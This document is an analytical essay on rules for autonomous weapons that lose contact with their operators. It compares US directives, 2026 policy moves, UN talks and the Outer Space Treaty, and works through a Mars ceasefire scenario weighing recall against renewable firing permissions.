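| Limits on an attack | Time | Time, area and other relevant limits |
| A semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed craft loses contact | It may not choose new targets | No specific rule |
| Supervised defense that needs no senior review | Crewed sites and craft | Also uncrewed vehicles and vessels |
| What testing must achieve | "Ensure" that the weapon works as intended | "Provide sufficient confidence" that it does |
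| Who can request a waiver | Three officials together | Any one of four officials |

The omission is less drastic than it looks, because the 2023 version lets a weapon avoid senior review as semi-autonomous only if it has no mode in which it acts as an autonomous weapon. A weapon designed to start choosing its own targets when the link failed would have such a mode and would normally need approval. This may be why Scharre's paragraph-by-paragraph commentary does not mention the missing rule.

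The old rule also exempted autonomous weapons that senior officials had approved. It barred a semi-autonomous weapon that had lost contact from turning on a new target, but allowed it to attack one that an operator had selected beforehand. The rule would not have stopped that attack even if the war had ended in the meantime.

The 2012 rule specified what a weapon had to do when it lost contact with its operators. The 2023 version lists weak communications and jamming among the causes of failure and requires designers to reduce the risk of unintended attacks to "acceptable levels". It does not specify whether a weapon that loses contact should hold fire, return, or continue with its last orders.

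### American policy in 2026

On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by September 3, and to review it every year after that (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) thought this could lead to a major change in policy. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the update, and therefore whether it contains a new rule on lost communications.

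The memorandum requires military AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed", but it sets no time limit for the correction. If a weapon near Mars destroyed the wrong satellite before an order reached it, the order could correct the weapon's later behavior but could not undo the attack. The memorandum also requires the government to ensure that no company can disable a military AI system without government approval. This rule concerns suppliers and would not stop commanders from building in their own recall order.

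The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April without announcing it. Bloomberg News reviewed the document and described it in June, in a report carried by NDTV. According to the doctrine, people currently initiate actions, but the military may move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also says the speed of future wars "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The doctrine warns against relying too much on AI and holds commanders responsible for following the law of war.

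The Pentagon responded that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI does not select or strike targets by itself. It was describing current practice, so its response can be true even if the doctrine is right about a possible future. But the response is not a reliable guide to what the Pentagon will permit later, because Directive 3000.09 allows autonomous weapons that pass its reviews.

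Congress has considered making some of these policies law. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved rules for autonomous weapons as part of its annual defense bill. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon and intervene in or end its attack, and the weapon would need a fail-safe that enabled manual control. The military would have to record the data and logic behind each choice of target and keep a central database of failures and near misses. The bill would also ban using AI to decide on a nuclear launch.

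The rules would be difficult to apply beyond the Moon. Most weapons near Mars would break the law if operators must be able to intervene before the weapon does harm, but nearly any weapon with a receiver would comply if operators only have to be able to send an order to stop. In July the Arms Control Association considered final passage uncertain. The House committee's version is less detailed and would mainly require the Pentagon to update its directive.

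The Pentagon is expanding its use of autonomous weapons. On September 30, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, according to The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026). The Pentagon wants to establish the command by October 2027, but Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* described support in Congress as doubtful.

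### UN talks and the Outer Space Treaty

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. Governments have discussed them since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. In 2023 they asked a group of experts to draft elements of a possible agreement in time for the convention's next review conference, scheduled for November 16 to 20, 2026. The convention's members decide by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement. The UN General Assembly decides by majority vote. In December 2024 it approved further consultations by 166 votes to three, but its resolutions do not bind governments.

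Much of the disagreement is about how much control people must keep. The United States favors "appropriate levels of human judgment", while campaigners want "meaningful human control". The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, wants people to be able to intervene and switch a weapon off in time, and wants a ban on autonomous weapons that attack people. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has called for a ban on all lethal autonomous weapons. The Red Cross's requirement that people can intervene in time would have the clearest effect far from Earth, because it would rule out any weapon that could finish its attack before an order to stop arrived.

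Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty restricts some weapons in space, whoever or whatever controls them. Countries may not put nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit around Earth, on the Moon or another celestial body, or anywhere else in space. On celestial bodies, the treaty also bans military bases, military maneuvers and tests of any type of weapon.

Article IV does not ban ordinary weapons in open space, so it allows a satellite that destroys others by ramming them to orbit Earth. It probably also allows one to orbit Mars, since most governments apply the stricter rules for celestial bodies, which include a ban on weapons tests, only to their surfaces. The Moon Agreement of 1979 extends its own restrictions to orbits around the Moon, but few countries have joined it, and the United States, Russia and China have not.

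### Judging a target from old information

The law of war applies in space, and three of its rules depend on up-to-date information. Distinction requires attackers to aim only at military targets. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Precautions require attackers to do what they reasonably can to verify a target, and to cancel the attack if they learn that it would break either of the other two rules.

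Suppose an enemy relay satellite near Mars carries military messages in the morning and is handed over to a civilian expedition at noon. Its orbit and appearance stay the same. A weapon's sensors could measure the satellite's position to within a few meters without detecting that it was no longer a lawful target. People on Earth might learn of the handover at once, but their message would take at least 20 minutes to reach the weapon.

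Whether an attack is proportionate can change just as quickly. A crew capsule approaching the relay at 100 meters per second would travel 120 kilometers in the 20 minutes its picture took to reach Earth. Even if a commander replied at once, the order would arrive 40 minutes after the picture was taken, and the capsule would have covered 240 kilometers. The commander could predict that movement if the capsule was coasting, but not if it was about to fire its engine. The weapon could check the target's surroundings for a capsule just before attacking, but it would lack the latest news about the war that commanders on Earth would have.

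Legally, commanders are judged by the information they had or could reasonably have obtained when they decided. But a commander who sends a weapon to Mars knows that the information will be old, and should allow for changes that might happen before the attack.

The likelihood of a change depends on how long the commander's information has to last. If a target's status changes at random about once every T days, the chance of at least one change in t days is

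P = 1 − e^(−t / T)

If a target's status changes on average once every ten days, the chance of a change is 0.3 percent during a 40-minute round trip and 75 percent during a two-week loss of contact around solar conjunction. Long losses of contact are therefore much more dangerous than signal delay, at least for a target whose status changes this slowly. During a ceasefire negotiation, a target's status could change within minutes.

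### Permission in advance

*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes that commanders authorize a weapon's actions beforehand in an "advance control directive". The idea comes from medicine, where people can record which treatments they would want if they became unable to decide. Commanders would make the decision in consultation with experts and without time pressure, and would remain responsible for what the weapon did.

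Under Devitt's proposal, commanders would spend longer on planning than on writing the weapon's instructions. They would work with the weapon in simulations, exercises and trials until they were confident that it could identify legitimate targets. The simulations would slow down the decisions of a weapon that normally acts too fast for people to follow, and speed up those of a weapon that waits for weeks between decisions. Devitt developed the proposal for weapons that act unusually fast or slowly, or in large numbers, but it also suits weapons that are too far away to supervise.

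Her reasoning rests on the usual conditions for moral responsibility. A person must be free to decide, know enough, and be able to foresee the consequences. A commander who has watched a weapon handle hundreds of simulated encounters can foresee more than one who has only read a description. But the simulations may still not prepare the commander for what an opponent does.

The comparison with medicine also has limits. Patients consent to what happens to their own bodies, while commanders authorize force against other people, who have not consented. A doctor who notices that a patient's instructions don't fit the situation can ask the family, but a weapon that has lost contact has only its software to interpret its instructions.

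Devitt does not lay down particular limits for such a directive, but one for a weapon near Mars would need at least these:

- **Target:** one named satellite, identified by its orbit and radio signals, rather than a type of satellite.
- **Place:** a maximum distance from the craft the weapon is protecting.
- **Time:** a start and an expiry date, kept by a clock that the targeting software cannot change.
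- **Number:** one attack, after which the weapon must wait for people to review it.
- **Records:** the data and the rule behind the decision, sent to Earth before the attack.

A weapon that destroys itself on impact, as DART did, has to send its records before it hits. At a delay of 20 minutes, the last pictures would still be on their way at impact, but they would reach Earth as long as the antenna had a clear path. If the link were jammed, a second craft would have to store the records.

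### A ceasefire at Mars

Suppose Mars is 360 million kilometers away, so a signal takes 20 minutes each way. An armed spacecraft there has permission to attack one enemy satellite. Its operators on Earth send it an update every ten minutes. Two governments sign a ceasefire that takes effect immediately. Officers need ten minutes to confirm the news and get approval for a recall.

| Time | Event |
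|---|---|
| 12:00 | Earth sends the last update before the ceasefire |
| 12:05 | The governments sign the ceasefire |
| 12:15 | Earth sends the recall |
| 12:20 | The update from 12:00 reaches the spacecraft |
| 12:32 | The spacecraft has its first chance to attack |
| 12:35 | The recall arrives |
| 12:52 | Earth learns what the spacecraft did at 12:32 |

If its orders are to attack unless recalled, the spacecraft destroys the satellite 27 minutes after the ceasefire. This happens because of both the signal delay and the ten minutes people took to approve the recall. A recall sent at 12:05 would have arrived at 12:25, in time to prevent the attack. But if the spacecraft had been able to attack at 12:22, even a recall sent immediately would have arrived too late.

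Now suppose the spacecraft must hold fire unless Earth renews its permission. Each update extends the permission until ten minutes after it arrives, so the update sent at 12:00 extends it until 12:30. The next update is due to leave Earth at 12:10, but by then the officer on duty has heard about the ceasefire and does not send it. The officer can withhold the update without approval from above, which the recall requires. The permission runs out at 12:30, two minutes before the spacecraft could have attacked.

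Operators on Earth can renew the permission every ten minutes despite the 40-minute round trip, because they do not have to wait for replies. However, each renewal is based on what they knew 20 minutes before it arrived. The table shows what the spacecraft would do at different times under each rule.

| First chance to attack | Attack unless recalled | Hold fire unless renewed |
|---|---|---|
| 12:28, link working | Attacks | Attacks |
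| 12:32, link working | Attacks | Holds fire |
| 12:40, link working | Holds fire | Holds fire |
| 12:40, link lost since 12:21 | Attacks | Holds fire |
| 12:40, link lost since 12:21, war continuing | Attacks, as its commanders want | Holds fire, although its commanders want an attack |

Neither rule prevents an attack at 12:28. Requiring renewal helps most when the link fails, because a recall would never arrive. If permission instead lasts until it is recalled, adding an expiry time would limit the damage. If the permission ended at 18:00 regardless of contact, the spacecraft could violate the ceasefire for almost six hours, but not for weeks.

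Commanders can also combine the rules by renewing the permission for six hours at a time and sending a recall if the war ends sooner. The recall would still arrive at 12:35 if the link were working, and otherwise the permission would expire on its own.

Negotiators could solve part of the problem by starting the ceasefire later at Mars. The Treaty of Ghent, which ended the War of 1812 between Britain and the United States, made a similar allowance because news travelled by ship. It let captors keep ships taken up to 12 days after ratification near the North American coast, and up to 120 days after in the most distant waters. A ceasefire that took effect near Mars an hour after signing would leave time for the recall in this example, but it would not help a spacecraft that had lost contact.

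### Stale consent, late audits and jamming

The simplest objection to advance authorization is that the facts on which a commander approves an attack may no longer hold when the weapon acts. Permissions that expire quickly reduce this risk, and a weapon can check for some changes itself, such as a capsule near its target. But it can't detect a ceasefire, a change of owner or a surrender sent to Earth unless someone sends it that information. A commander who cannot rule out such changes should therefore authorize less the longer the weapon may be out of contact.

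Auditing a weapon's decisions later can show whether the commander, the programmers or the sensors were at fault, and it can prevent the same mistake from happening again, but it cannot restore a satellite or undo the start of a war. Preventing a repeat also takes time. If ten weapons near Mars shared a software error, Earth would learn of the first wrong attack after 20 minutes and would need at least another 20 to stop the others. Limiting each weapon to one attack before a review would keep it from repeating the mistake, but all ten could still make it once. Commanders could reduce that danger by authorizing only one weapon at a time.

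Audits also need people to carry them out. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials responsible for ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Ten officials are a small sample, and some of the projects were at an early stage. The division that helps teach the Pentagon's guidelines for responsible AI had filled only three of its ten positions by February. A government that relies on later audits in place of live control would need many more auditors.

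The most serious military objection to making weapons hold fire when they lose contact is that it encourages jamming, because an opponent could disarm a weapon by blocking the signals that renew its permission to fire. Relays and narrow radio beams make jamming harder. Longer permissions make it less useful, because an opponent would have to block renewals of a six-hour permission for up to six hours before it ran out. But the weapon could also keep fighting for up to six hours after a ceasefire if the order to stop did not reach it, so no permission length removes both dangers.

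Which danger matters more depends on the cost of each mistake. Let q be the chance that the permission is no longer valid, W the cost of a wrongful attack and B the cost of missing a justified one. On average, the weapon should hold fire if

q · W > (1 − q) · B

If there is a 5 percent chance that the war has ended, holding fire is better when a wrongful attack would do more than 19 times as much harm as failing to attack while the war continues. Restarting a war could easily do that much more harm than sparing one satellite. The answer could be different for a weapon defending a crewed spacecraft, since holding fire might lead to deaths.

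The cause of the lost contact also matters. Deliberate jamming suggests that the opponent is still fighting, whereas solar interference does not. A weapon that could distinguish the two might keep its permission to attack for longer when jammed, but an opponent or a third country could then jam it to provoke an attack after a ceasefire. It would be safer to let a jammed spacecraft evade, and perhaps defend itself against an object on course to hit it, but not search for targets.

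A stricter rule would ban armed systems wherever people cannot recall them in time. A weapon would have to announce each attack and wait long enough for people to object. If people needed ten minutes to decide, the wait would be about ten minutes near the Moon and 50 minutes in the Mars example. If the announcement or the reply might not get through, the weapon would have to hold fire until Earth confirmed the attack. This rule might still allow a slow attack on a satellite that could not move, but it would prevent nearly all defense against a fast attack near Mars.

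Such a ban would be hard to verify, because inspectors could not easily tell from outside whether a spacecraft's software waits for approval. Yet Article IV already bans nuclear weapons in orbit without giving anyone the right to inspect satellites there. Countries would also give up little by accepting a ban near Mars now, since none is known to have a weapon there or anything that would need a weapon to defend it.
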